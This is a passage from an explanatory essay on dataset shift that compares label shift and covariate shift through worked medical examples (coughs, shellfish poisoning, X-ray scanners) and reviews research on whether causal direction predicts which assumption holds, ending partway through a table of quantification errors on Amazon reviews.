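Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and three numbers describe the population, namely the prevalence of the disease, the symptom's frequency among sick people, and its frequency among healthy people. An outbreak is enough to explain label shift, because only the prevalence changes. Under covariate shift all three numbers change, and they have to change in a way that keeps the probability of disease the same both for people with the symptom and for people without it.

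The odds that a person with a cough is ill equal the overall odds of illness multiplied by the ratio of the cough rate among ill people to the rate among healthy people. In training, that is 1:9 times 4, or 4:9. When prevalence rises to 16.7%, the overall odds become 1.81 times as high. Under covariate shift, the odds for people with a cough stay at 4:9, so the ratio of the cough rates has to fall by the same factor, from 4 to 2.21. The odds for people without a cough must also stay the same, so the ratio of the no-cough rates has to fall by that factor too, from 0.25 to 0.138. Both conditions hold only if the cough rate is 92% among ill people and 42% among healthy people.

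For covariate shift to hold, the illness would have to spread while something else changed how often ill and well people cough, by exactly the amounts that cancel the effect of the spread. If the first two numbers changed as in the last column but 20% of well people still had a cough, the chance that a person with a cough is ill would be 48% instead of 31%, and covariate shift would be false.

Both cough rates belong to one mechanism, and a single event such as a smoky month could raise them together, so counting three separate coincidences would be an exaggeration. Label shift needs a change in one mechanism, and covariate shift needs changes in two. The stronger objection to covariate shift is that its two changes must match.

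*Phenomenological Causality* makes the same point with a toy. A child places a ball somewhere on a sloping track, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. The starting position is the cause and the speed is the effect. An older child may choose higher starting positions, which changes only the distribution of the cause. Moving the light barriers further along, where the ball has lost some speed, changes only the mechanism. But changing the distribution of speeds while keeping the same distribution of starting positions for each speed would require changing both the child's behaviour and the barriers, and adjusting one to suit the other. The paper calls this "contrived tuning".

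The paper also proves that a change in the cause alone cannot leave P(cause|effect) as it was. Suppose that the features cause the class, that every feature value can occur with every class, and that the feature distribution changes from P(X) to Q(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. If P(X|Y) stayed the same too, Bayes' theorem would give

Q(x) · P(y|x) / Q(y) = P(x) · P(y|x) / P(y),

and so Q(x) · P(y) = P(x) · Q(y) for every x and y. Adding up over the classes gives Q(x) = P(x), which contradicts the assumption that the feature distribution changed. The proof does not cover the exception noted earlier, in which the features determine the class with certainty and both assumptions can hold. In that case, *Dive into Deep Learning* notes, label shift methods are often more convenient, because they work with a short list of classes instead of high-dimensional features.

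Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) prove in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that if either P(cause) or the mechanism, P(effect|cause), changes, then both P(effect) and P(cause|effect) change. The proof assumes faithfulness, which excludes exact cancellations such as the earlier case in which an outbreak and a new medicine together left the cough rate at 26%.

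In the cough example, the result implies that covariate shift is false if illness causes coughs and only one thing changed, either the prevalence or the cough mechanism. Label shift is true only if the prevalence changed.

### The same numbers with the arrow reversed

Coughing is an unlikely cause of disease, so the reverse calculation needs a different story. Let the feature be whether a person ate shellfish at a festival, and the class whether they had food poisoning the next day. Keep all the numbers from the cough example. Now the causal process consists of the share of people who ate shellfish and the illness rates among those who did and did not:

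| | Training | Test, covariate shift | Test, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who ate shellfish | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| Illness rate among those who did | 31% | 31% | 80% |
| Illness rate among those who did not | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20% |

This time covariate shift is the simple explanation. More people ate shellfish, and the risk of eating it stayed the same. Label shift also requires the odds of illness to rise ninefold, both for people who ate shellfish and for people who did not.

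Contaminated kitchens might raise both risks, but the size of the increase also has to match the share of people who chose shellfish. The odds must rise ninefold if that share is 50%, but only 4.5-fold if it is 40%. Nothing about a festival would make the severity of contamination depend on how many people chose one dish.

### Why coordination counts against an assumption

Which assumption changes fewer numbers depends on which numbers we count. We could also describe the cough data by the overall cough rate and the chances of illness with and without a cough. Covariate shift would then change one number and label shift would change three, even though illness still causes coughs. Causal direction gives a reason to prefer the first description. An outbreak can change prevalence alone, and a new medicine can change only the cough rate among the ill. The chance that a person with a cough is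 ill depends on both, and no ordinary event acts on it directly.

*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) formalises this count. It proves that, under one way of storing several datasets' distributions as probability tables, the factorisation with the fewest changes in mechanism gives the shortest description. An analyst could make that comparison with test labels, but without them it is circular, because each assumption implies values for the missing labels that make its own factorisation the shorter one.

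Probabilities help show how much the coordination should matter. Schölkopf notes that one way to express independence of mechanisms is to give the mechanisms independent prior probabilities. Suppose that before looking at the test features, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that prevalence has changed and, independently, a 10% chance that the cough mechanism has. There is then a 9% chance that only prevalence changed and a 1% chance that both did. Covariate shift requires both to change and the new cough rates to match the new prevalence. If all pairs of cough rates are equally likely, the chance that both rates fall within five percentage points of the required values is at most 1%. Label shift is therefore at least 900 times as probable as anything close to covariate shift.

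The 900 is only as reliable as the invented numbers behind it, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones. But each number is a judgement about outbreaks, symptoms and coincidences, made without using the test features. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) similarly treats background knowledge of plausible shifts as critical, because most of its causal assumptions cannot be tested without labelled test data.

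The same calculation gives a 9% probability that only the cough mechanism changed, the same as for prevalence, so it provides no reason to prefer an outbreak over smoke as the explanation. It also leaves out selection. If the analyst thinks there is even a 1% chance that someone recruited the test population based on whether they cough, that is a hundred times the probability that covariate shift arose by coincidence.

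## When causal direction does not settle the choice

Suppose illness causes coughs and half of the test population coughs. The share of people who are ill could be 10%, 16.7%, 50% or 75%, depending on what raised the cough rate. If an outbreak alone raised it, the share is 50%, which is also the answer that label shift gives. The other three figures arise when one of the argument's premises fails.

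### Selection by features

In a town where 10% of people are ill, a clinic admits people with a cough 2.85 times as readily as people without one. Half of its patients then cough. The premise that no selection intervenes is false, but selecting people by their cough leaves the posterior unchanged. To see why, let S = 1 mean that the clinic admits a person. By Bayes' theorem,

P(y | x, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | x, y) · P(y|x) / P(S = 1 | x).

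If admission depends only on the features, the two admission probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves P(y|x). Covariate shift is therefore correct, even though the class causes the feature. Under it, 16.7% of the patients are ill. An analyst who assumed label shift because illness causes coughs would report three times as many.

The derivation does not use the direction of causation. It also works with features and classes swapped, so selection that depends only on the class produces label shift even where the features cause the class. A researcher studying the festival food poisoning, for example, might recruit equal numbers of ill and well people. Shellfish causes the illness, but label shift still holds between the festival crowd and the study participants. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* explains both assumptions through selection by class or by features, without mentioning causal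 direction.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives examples of both kinds of selection. Discarding blurred scans is selection by features, while admitting patients by disease is selection by class. The paper also describes a dataset of skin lesions with biopsy results. Doctors order a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, so suspicious lesions make up a larger share of the dataset than of all lesions. If the decision depended only on what the image shows, the chance of melanoma for a given image is the same in the dataset as among all lesions. If doctors also considered family history, the chance may differ between the two.

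Selection by features and class together can break both assumptions. Suppose the clinic admits only people who have a cough or are ill. Among patients with a cough, 31% are ill, as in the town. But every patient without a cough is ill, because the clinic turned away well people without a cough. Within the clinic, patients with a cough are therefore less likely to be ill than those without one. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

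### A changed mechanism

Suppose the symptom is a shadow on an X-ray instead of a cough, and it appears in 80% of ill people and 20% of well people. Prevalence stays at 10%, but the hospital buys a new scanner that produces the shadow in 47% of well people, so half of all images now show it. Label shift fails because the scanner changed how often well people's images show a shadow. Covariate shift fails too, because the chance that a person with a shadow is ill has fallen from 31% to 16%. Prevalence estimates based on either assumption would be too high.

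Castro and colleagues distinguish two changes of this sort by treating the patient's anatomy as a causal step between the disease and the image. In an acquisition shift, the same anatomy produces a different image, as with the new scanner. In a manifestation shift, the disease affects the anatomy differently. Hospitals can reduce an acquisition shift by aligning images and standardising their brightness, but Castro and colleagues see no way to correct a manifestation shift without strong assumptions about its form.

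Misidentifying the type of shift leads developers to apply the wrong correction. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Its developers see that the input data differ and correct for covariate shift by reweighting the training cases, but the model hardly improves. The hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the developers should have calibrated the measurements instead.

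Calibration is easier when the form of the change is known. In recordings of brain activity, a drift in the reference voltage affects nearby electrodes similarly, so technicians can remove much of the drift by subtracting an average across electrodes.

Images sometimes contain enough detail to show that something besides prevalence has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method that uses unlabelled images to distinguish changes in prevalence, changes in the images themselves and combinations of the two. The method worked on five types of real-world shift in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. This is consistent with the mixture condition, since a new scanner can leave traces that no mixture of the old images would contain. A scanner that only made healthy lungs look like diseased ones would leave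 no such trace. The paper uses "covariate shift" to mean a change in the characteristics of the input, which may also change the posterior.

### Subclasses

Suppose the illness has two types. Type A makes 90% of patients cough and type B makes 50% cough. In the training data, type A is three times as common as type B, so the cough rate among the ill is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

In the test data the proportions are reversed, and the rate falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. Well people still cough 20% of the time. If half the population coughs, then

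0.6q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5,

which gives q = 0.75. Three quarters of people are ill, while label shift reports half.

The symptoms of each type are the same as before. The argument fails because it assumes that P(cough|ill) describes only the mechanism, when it also depends on the mix of types. Because of this error, the analyst would also choose the worse classifier. Under label shift, classifying only people with a cough as ill would be 80% accurate, and classifying everyone as ill would be 50% accurate. The true figures are 65% and 75%.

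Treating type A, type B and "well" as three classes makes the label shift assumption hold again, but the cough rate alone cannot determine the share of people in each class. Half the population would cough if everyone had type B, or if 43% had type A and the rest were well. Knowing the symptoms of both types therefore narrows the prevalence only to between 43% and 100%. Adding a feature that distinguishes the types could narrow this range further.

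Fawcett and Flach accepted this objection for mobile phone fraud, and medical tests provide evidence that it matters in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy. In about a third of them, a test's accuracy among the ill or the well varied significantly with prevalence. In the pooled analysis, the share of well people who correctly tested negative fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. If the cough rate among the well rose with prevalence at the same pace, and the rate among the ill stayed the same, a 50% cough rate would imply a prevalence of 47% at the low end of that range and 36% at the high end.

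The same article describes larger differences between patients in an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, a positive result was 17 times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it, compared with only 3.8 times as likely among people with higher blood pressure. A clinic whose patients had a different mix of blood pressures could therefore get different error rates from the same test.

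A hidden subgroup may also affect who becomes ill. If smokers are more often ill and also cough more when well, a change in the share of smokers can alter the prevalence, the cough rates within each class and the posterior. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) gives the example of two hospitals with different demographics, where corrections for label shift and covariate shift both fail. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best predictor for the test data can still be identified under certain conditions, but only if the training data include additional recorded variables, so knowing that illness causes coughs is not enough.

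### Causes and effects among the features

Many classifiers use both causes and effects of the class. Suppose the analyst records age as well as coughing. Suppose also that 55% of old people and 5% of young people are ill, and that age affects coughing only through illness. In training, 10% of people are old, so prevalence is 10%. Only the age distribution changes in the test data, where 90% of people are old, so prevalence is 50% and half the population coughs.

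The correct assumption depends on which features the analyst uses. For coughing alone, label shift holds, since 80% of the ill and 20% of the well still cough. For age and coughing together, covariate shift holds:

| | Chance of illness, training | Chance of illness, test |
|---|---|---|
| Old, cough | 83% | 83% |
| Old, no cough | 23% | 23% |
| Young, cough | 17% | 17% |
| Young, no cough | 1.3% | 1.3% |

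Label shift fails for the two features together because the share of ill people who are old has risen from 55% to 99%. An analyst who assumes covariate shift and uses both features gets the correct prevalence of 50%. If the analyst drops the age column but still assumes covariate shift, the estimate is 16.7%. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines whether covariate shift still holds after an analyst reduces the features, and in this example it does not.

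von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, analyse this structure. Let D indicate whether a case comes from the training or the test data. If the change acts only on the causes, the joint distribution is

P(causes, Y, effects | D) = P(causes | D) · P(Y | causes) · P(effects | Y).

Only the first factor depends on D. Dividing by the distribution of the features cancels it:

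P(Y | causes, effects, D) = P(Y | causes) · P(effects | Y) / Σₖ P(k | causes) · P(effects | k),

where the sum runs over the classes k. The right-hand side does not contain D, so covariate shift holds. It would still hold if age also affected coughing directly, as long as the change itself did not. Label shift for coughing alone would then fail, because the cough rate among the ill would depend on their ages.

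For covariate shift to hold, the change must not act on the effects of the label. The new scanner violates this condition because it can produce a shadow, just as illness can. When an image shows a shadow, illness is less likely if the new scanner could have caused it. Knowing which scanner took the image therefore adds information about illness, which covariate shift rules out. This reasoning applies to external changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat sampling bias separately because the features then influence which cases enter the data.

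The change must not act directly on the class either. Suppose the age distribution stays as it was in training, but a new strain raises the risk of illness to 95% for the old and 45% for the young. Prevalence is again 50%, and label shift still holds for coughing alone. Neither assumption holds for both features together, because the chance of illness has changed for every combination of age and coughing, and the share of ill people who are old has fallen from 55% to 19%. The cough rate for each combination of age and class stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* calls this conditional probability shift.

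So the choice depends on where the change enters as well as on the direction of the arrows. Here, unlabelled data can help locate the change. If only the age distribution changed, 53% of old people and 23% of young people should cough in the test data, as in training. With the new strain, the figures would be 77% and 47%. Covariate shift alone does not predict the cough rate at each age, but the causal account in which only age changed does. The features can therefore refute that account but not confirm it, because another change might leave the same cough rates.

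### What the label records

A column headed "diagnosis" can record a cause of the image or an effect of it. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole can change a doctor's visual judgement that it is "suspicious", so the image causes that label. The edit would not affect a laboratory's biopsy result, which Castro and colleagues treat as a stand-in for the disease and therefore as a cause of the image. Butler and colleagues instead treat both the biopsy result and the skin's appearance as effects of the disease. The difference matters little if biopsy results are rarely wrong.

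The two kinds of label can require different assumptions for the same images. With the original scanner, a reader might mark 60% of images with a shadow as suspicious and none of the others. An outbreak then raises prevalence from 10% to 50%, so the share of images with a shadow rises from 26% to 50%. A developer predicting illness should assume label shift, but one predicting the reader's marks should assume covariate shift, because the reader still marks 60% of images with a shadow. The share of marked images rises from 16% to 30%, whereas assuming label shift would give an estimate of 43%.

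Some labels are neither purely a cause of the input nor purely an effect of it. A radiologist's report, for example, may depend on blood tests as well as the image. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes three views of handwritten digits: the intended digit causes the image, the image causes the label, or hidden variables cause both. The same issue arises with text, and *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) classifies text tasks by how people collected the data.

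Labels can also change because the people assigning them change their standards. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and describe it as a change in P(Y|X). In the TU Delft thesis *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, Ianatchkova (2026) argues that this definition is too broad, because radiologists may label images differently when a new scanner changes how a disease looks, even if their standards stay the same. Ianatchkova therefore separates the true state from the assigned label and defines annotation shift as a change in P(label|true state).

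The thesis also proposes a way to look for such a shift between two hospitals, in which developers train a classifier on each hospital's labels and test it on the other's. If hospital B has a lower threshold for a positive label, A's classifier should predict too few positives at B, and B's classifier too many at A. In simulations, a lower threshold and a sicker population each raised the share of positive labels from 50% to about 76%, but only the lower threshold produced large errors in opposite directions.

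The pattern was weaker on real hip X-rays, where Ianatchkova lowered the threshold for osteoarthritis by one grade. The share of predictions that were too high minus the share that were too low was 12 percentage points when A's classifier was tested on A's labels, −2 points when it was tested on B's, and 18 points when B's classifier was tested on A's. Ianatchkova also found that a change in how the disease appears can partly reproduce the pattern, and concluded that observed data alone cannot always identify annotation shift. The method needs labels from both hospitals, so it cannot help an analyst whose test data are unlabelled.

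### When the features determine the class

When the features determine the class with certainty, covariate shift and label shift can both hold, and the advice in *Dive into Deep Learning* is that label shift methods are then often more convenient. A small example shows when this advice works. Suppose every image shows a tabby cat, a Siamese cat or a dog, and nobody could mistake a cat for a dog. A classifier is less reliable. It recognises every tabby and every dog, but calls half of the Siamese cats dogs. In training, it therefore recognises 90% of cats, so the label shift estimate is the share of images it calls cats divided by 0.9:

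| | Tabby | Siamese | Dog | True share of cats | Label shift estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Test, same mix of cats | 64% | 16% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Test, more Siamese cats | 20% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 56% |

Covariate shift holds for both test sets, because a Siamese is a cat wherever it appears. Label shift holds only where the mix of cat breeds stays the same. If the input fully determines the label and the class definitions do not change, covariate shift is guaranteed but label shift is not.

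Reweighting the training images to match the test features would give 80% for both test sets. This is easy with three kinds of image, since each Siamese in the last row gets a weight of 6. With real photographs, the developer has to estimate a weight for every image, and a few rare images with large weights can make the result unreliable. A label shift method needs only one weight per class. That is a good reason to use it when both assumptions hold, but not evidence that label shift holds. The choice would not matter with a perfect classifier, because counting its predictions would give the right share of cats in both test sets.

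### Diagrams that mark what changed

Defenders of the causal approach can reply that these cases refute only the short rule about direction. Butler and colleagues write, "Where shifts enter the causal graph matters." A selection diagram marks where they enter with a square node that has arrows to every variable whose mechanism differs between training and test. Analysts can represent selective admission with a separate node that has arrows from whatever influences admission.

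In such a diagram, the posterior for a chosen set of features stays fixed if those features block every path between the square and the class (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*). A feature in the middle of a chain blocks the path. For example, once the analyst knows a person's age, a change in the age distribution provides no further information about illness. A common effect opens a path when the analyst observes it, as the shadow did for illness and the scanner. The analyst can check label shift in the same way, by asking whether the class blocks every path between the square and the features.

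For the example in which age affects illness and illness causes coughs, the diagrams generally give these answers:

| What changed | Coughing alone | Age and coughing together |
|---|---|---|
| Age distribution | Label shift | Covariate shift |
| Risk of illness at each age | Label shift | Neither |
| Cough rates among the ill or the well | Neither | Neither |
| Admission by cough | Covariate shift | Covariate shift |

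A diagram can also show which features to leave out. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* describes a flu classifier that uses age, exposure to the virus and body temperature. The sites differ in their age distributions and in how they measure temperature. Dropping temperature leaves a posterior that is the same at every site, but the classifier loses a useful symptom. The paper notes that this approach excludes changes that act directly on the class.

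Sometimes developers can remove part of a feature instead. In Butler and colleagues' melanoma example, doctors draw marks on suspicious skin, a habit that varies between clinics. A classifier may learn to associate the marks with cancer. The diagram separates the stable path through the skin's appearance from the unstable path through the marks, so developers can edit the marks out of the training images and keep the lesions.

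The analyst then needs to know much more than the direction of one causal arrow. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with a skin cancer classifier that uses causes of the disease and two symptoms. One symptom differs between the training and test populations because their skin tones differ. The other may or may not have changed. Including it could improve the predictions if it has not changed, but only the causes are safe to use if it has. They stress that no amount of training data can show whether it has changed.

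Castro and colleagues point out that leaving an arrow out is also a strong assumption, because it means one variable has no direct effect on another. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in a hospital's workflow or professional norms may be hard to represent. In the cough example, an analyst needs to know whether an outbreak, a smoky month or an admission rule raised the cough rate to draw the right diagram. An analyst who does not know this has several candidate diagrams, each with its own estimate of how many people are ill.

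## Whether causal direction predicts what happens in practice

If causal direction is a good guide, experts who know whether the features cause the class should pick the right shift assumption more often than chance. A direct test would need many pairs of labelled training and test sets. Experts would state the causal direction and choose an assumption without seeing the test labels. Researchers would then use the labels to check whether the posterior, the class-conditional distributions or neither had stayed the same. None of the studies that bear most closely on the question did this. They tested other consequences of the causal argument, or compared methods on shifts their researchers had created.

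### Extra unlabelled features

The oldest of these tests comes from semi-supervised learning, which involves no shift. A developer has a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones from the same distribution, and hopes the unlabelled ones will improve the classifier. On their own, the unlabelled cases can only improve the estimate of the feature distribution P(X), so they help with the posterior only if P(X) carries information about it.

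Schölkopf and colleagues used independence of mechanisms to predict when unlabelled data helps to train a classifier. If the features cause the class, P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y|X) is the mechanism, so learning more about one gives no information about the other. If the class causes the features, P(X) is a mixture of the class-conditional distributions, and its shape can indicate the boundaries between classes.

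Suppose a blood measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 in well people and on 5 in ill people, each with a standard deviation of 1. A thousand unlabelled measurements form two separate humps, and a few labelled cases are enough to tell which hump is which. Illness also causes coughs, but unlabelled data on coughs are less helpful because a cough rate has no humps to separate. Unlabelled features should therefore not help causal prediction, but they may or may not help anticausal prediction.

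Schölkopf and colleagues checked this in 2012 against other researchers' published results. They classed a dataset as causal if they believed its features mainly caused the outcome, and as anticausal or confounded if at least one feature was an effect of the outcome or shared a hidden cause with it. They set unclear cases aside.

| Published results | Causal group | Anticausal or confounded group |
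|---|---|---|
| 8 benchmark datasets, 11 semi-supervised methods | 1 dataset, no significant gain | Gains in most datasets |
| 26 datasets from a public repository, 6 classifiers | 3 datasets, no significant gain | Gains in several datasets |
| 31 datasets with numerical outcomes | 9 datasets, little gain (p = 0.6523) | 7 datasets, gains in all (p = 0.0156) |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the classification results include only four causal datasets. Schölkopf and colleagues also call their sorting of those datasets subjective, and they were testing their own hypothesis.

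With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the smallest p-value the test can give. It means that all seven improved, but it would be the same if every improvement were tiny. Nine datasets are too few to rule out a modest effect of unlabelled data in the causal group, even with a p-value of 0.6523. Establishing that the two groups differ would require comparing them directly, because a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other isn't enough.

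Combining anticausal and confounded datasets also limits what we can conclude about shift from the results, because the causal argument supports neither assumption when a hidden cause affects both features and class.

### Language tasks

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* compares the groups directly, using language tasks. Its sorting rule is also easier to apply, because whichever item existed first is usually the cause. Someone who writes a summary starts from the article, so a program that summarises articles predicts an effect from its cause. A reviewer has an opinion before writing the review, so a program that infers the opinion from the text predicts a cause from its effect. Translation can be either, depending on which language the original was written in.

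The researchers collected published results and averaged the improvement over a comparable baseline:

| Average gain | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unlabelled text | 0.04 points (55 results) | 1.70 points (50 results) | 0.011 |
| From adapting to a new domain | 5.18 points (22 results) | 1.26 points (11 results) | 0.023 |

The gains from unlabelled text agree with the prediction, but individual results varied widely. Their standard deviation was 4.23 points for causal tasks and 2.05 for anticausal ones. If both sets of gains followed bell curves, a randomly chosen anticausal result would beat a randomly chosen causal one only about 64% of the time. Many results also come from the same few kinds of task, so they are less independent than the significance test assumes. The researchers warn that selection bias and uneven effort across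 tasks may have exaggerated the gap.

The figures on adaptation are harder to interpret. Adaptation here means adjusting a model trained on one kind of text to another, using a few labelled examples of the new kind. The researchers expected larger gains on causal tasks because the posterior should stay the same when the features change. But the opposite expectation is just as reasonable. If the posterior hasn't changed, a well-fitted model is already right in the new domain and should gain little from adaptation. A large gain might mean that the posterior had changed, or that the original model fitted poorly in the region where the new cases lie, which Schölkopf and colleagues warn can happen with limited data. The average gain of 5.18 points is therefore poor evidence that covariate shift held.

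In one experiment, the researchers controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by replacing each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, then made either the original or the encrypted version the effect by adding random errors to it. Unlabelled text raised the translation score by 2 to 4 points when the program predicted the effect, and by 38 points when it predicted the cause. The training method may explain some of this difference, because the program learned from unlabelled text by repairing damaged sentences, which is much like recovering a clean cause from a noisy effect.

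The researchers also measured independence through compression. If the cause and the mechanism share no information, describing the cause and then the effect given the cause should take fewer bits than describing them in the reverse order. The causal order took fewer bits in five of six sets of translations. For English originals with Spanish translations, it took 2,080 kilobits and the reverse order took 2,427. The exception was French originals translated into English, where the causal order took 759 kilobits and the reverse order took 703. The researchers know of no established way to test whether such differences are statistically significant.

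Semi-supervised learning and compression both test whether the distribution of the cause carries information about the mechanism. Shift assumptions depend on the other part of independence, that changing the cause does not change the mechanism. Evidence for one part makes the other more believable, but a translator's habits (the mechanism) could be unrelated to the original texts (the cause) and still change from one year to the next.

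### Convergence rates

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning*, derived how fast a learner can improve in each direction. Their learner has m labelled training cases and n unlabelled test cases. There are k possible feature values in the causal setting and k′ classes in the anticausal one. The excess loss measures how much worse the learner's predicted probabilities are than the best possible ones. Ignoring constant factors, it shrinks as follows:

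| Causal direction | What changed | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Features cause the class | P(X) only (covariate shift) | k/m |
| Features cause the class | P(Y\|X) | Does not shrink to zero |
| Class causes the features | P(Y) only (label shift) | 1/n + k′/(m + n) |
| Class causes the features | P(X\|Y) only | k′/n + 1/(m + n) |
| Class causes the features | Both P(Y) and P(X\|Y) | (k′ + 1)/n |

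Under covariate shift, n does not appear, because the labelled training data contain all the available information about the posterior. Under label shift, the term 1/n is the error from estimating the new prevalence. The developer can estimate that prevalence only from test data, so collecting more training cases does not reduce this term.

In the last row, the learner succeeds using unlabelled test data alone, even though prevalence and the mechanism have both changed. This works because Wu and colleagues assume that the learner knows what family of distributions each class follows, such as bell curves, that no hidden cause affects both features and class, and that the mixture of classes can be separated in only one way. With two bell curves, the learner can work out each curve's position and size from the test data, but still needs a few labels or a further restriction to know which curve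 belongs to which class. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures of yes-or-no variables can generally be separated in more than one way. A cough rate of 50%, for instance, gives one equation for three unknowns.

These theorems take the causal direction and the kind of shift as given, so they cannot show that the direction predicts the shift. When the direction is unknown, Wu and colleagues recommend modelling the data in whichever direction allows faster learning, even if that direction is physically impossible. In one simulation, the anticausal model learned faster because it had three parameters and the causal model had four. After a restriction reduced the causal model to one parameter, it learned faster than the anticausal model.

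Wu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits also show that causal direction alone does not determine whether added data helps. In every case, the intended digit causes the image. They started with 100 labelled images of two digits and added 500 labelled images from another source. Adding digits from a postal dataset raised accuracy at telling 3 from 8 from 57.5% to 84%, but lowered it for 4 and 7 from 85.4% to 52.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding coloured versions of the original images did not lower accuracy for either pair. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to their model, which only approximates real images. They also note that, within each class, the coloured digits were closer to the originals than the postal digits were.

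### Predictors that use only causes

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). The paper tests the popular recommendation to make a classifier robust by using only features that cause the class. The reasoning behind this recommendation is that causal mechanisms should work the same way everywhere.

Nastl and Hardt took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a dataset that divided naturally into domains. For example, they trained models to predict who votes in US presidential elections using data from outside the South, then tested them on the South. They selected a set of features that almost certainly affect the outcome and a larger set that arguably do, based on published research and, for some hospital data, a doctor's advice. In the diabetes task,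 they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They counted obesity as only arguably a cause, because insulin treatment can increase weight.

The main results come from 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less between domains than that of models that used only causes. Five tasks had clear effects of the outcome among their features, and adding these effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain every time. Algorithms designed to find causal or stable relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the features that were arguably causes.

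The strict selection often kept very few features, such as 4 of 25 for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital. In seven tasks, models based on these features did little more than predict the most common class for everybody. The larger set of arguable causes mostly avoids this problem, but it still did not beat the full set. Mistakes in sorting the features are also unlikely to explain these results. Nastl and Hardt added and removed features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task, and almost none clearly beat the full set. The exceptions all came from a task about school exercises, where models did better in new schools without the feature that recorded which skill an exercise tested, even though that feature is clearly a cause of whether a student answers correctly.

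Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these, and that supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which the methods work. They add that social scientists never expected causal relationships to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Such differences are a reason to doubt that a mechanism will stay the same in a new place, as covariate shift and label shift both require when they are justified by causal direction.

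The accuracy results are weaker evidence against using causal direction to choose a shift assumption, because they concern the choice of features instead. Nastl and Hardt withheld all data from the new domain during training, so their models could not adapt to it and did not need to assume which distribution had stayed the same.

The earlier example with age and coughing shows the same pattern. Age affects illness, illness causes coughs, and the share of old people rises from 10% to 90% while everything else stays the same. If the rule uses only age, the most accurate one in training classifies every old person as ill. If it uses both features, the most accurate one classifies old people with a cough as ill.

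| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Age only | 91% | 59% |
| Age and coughing | 93.5% | 81.5% |

Using both the cause and the effect gives higher accuracy in both populations than using the cause alone, and a smaller drop between them. The causal account is still exactly right, because only the distribution of the cause changed and covariate shift holds for either set of features. Accuracy falls because most people in the test population are old, and age alone poorly predicts which old people are ill. A drop in accuracy therefore does not show that the posterior has changed.

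As a possible explanation for their results, Nastl and Hardt argue that if every domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the classifier with the lowest error in one domain also has the lowest error in the rest. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, which is covariate shift, but it doesn't hold for every positive reweighting. In the cough example, label shift is such a reweighting, but the best rule changes from calling everybody well to calling people who cough ill. Their explanation would therefore require covariate shift to hold, at least roughly, for the full set of features. The datasets have labels in every domain, so researchers could check this, and could use the same data to test experts' choices directly.

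### The cost of the wrong assumption

González and colleagues measured the errors that result when a method's assumption is false. They compared six methods of estimating the share of positive reviews in batches of about 500 Amazon reviews of books and electronics, counting a review as positive if it had more than three stars. One method averages the training posterior over the test cases, which is correct under covariate shift. Another, Saerens and colleagues' iterative method, is designed for label shift.

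The researchers created the shifts by resampling. To produce label shift, they changed the share of positive reviews. To produce covariate shift, they changed the mix of books and electronics but kept the same share of positive reviews in each category. The posterior then stays the same as long as the text reveals which kind of product it describes. When half the training reviews were positive, the average errors, in percentage points, were:

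| What changed | Averaging the posterior | Saerens and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Share of positive reviews, from 50% to 25% or 75% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Share of books, by 50 percentage points | 1.3–1.4 | 2.3–3.0 |
| All books to all electronics, or the reverse | 5.5–6.5 | 11.5–20 |

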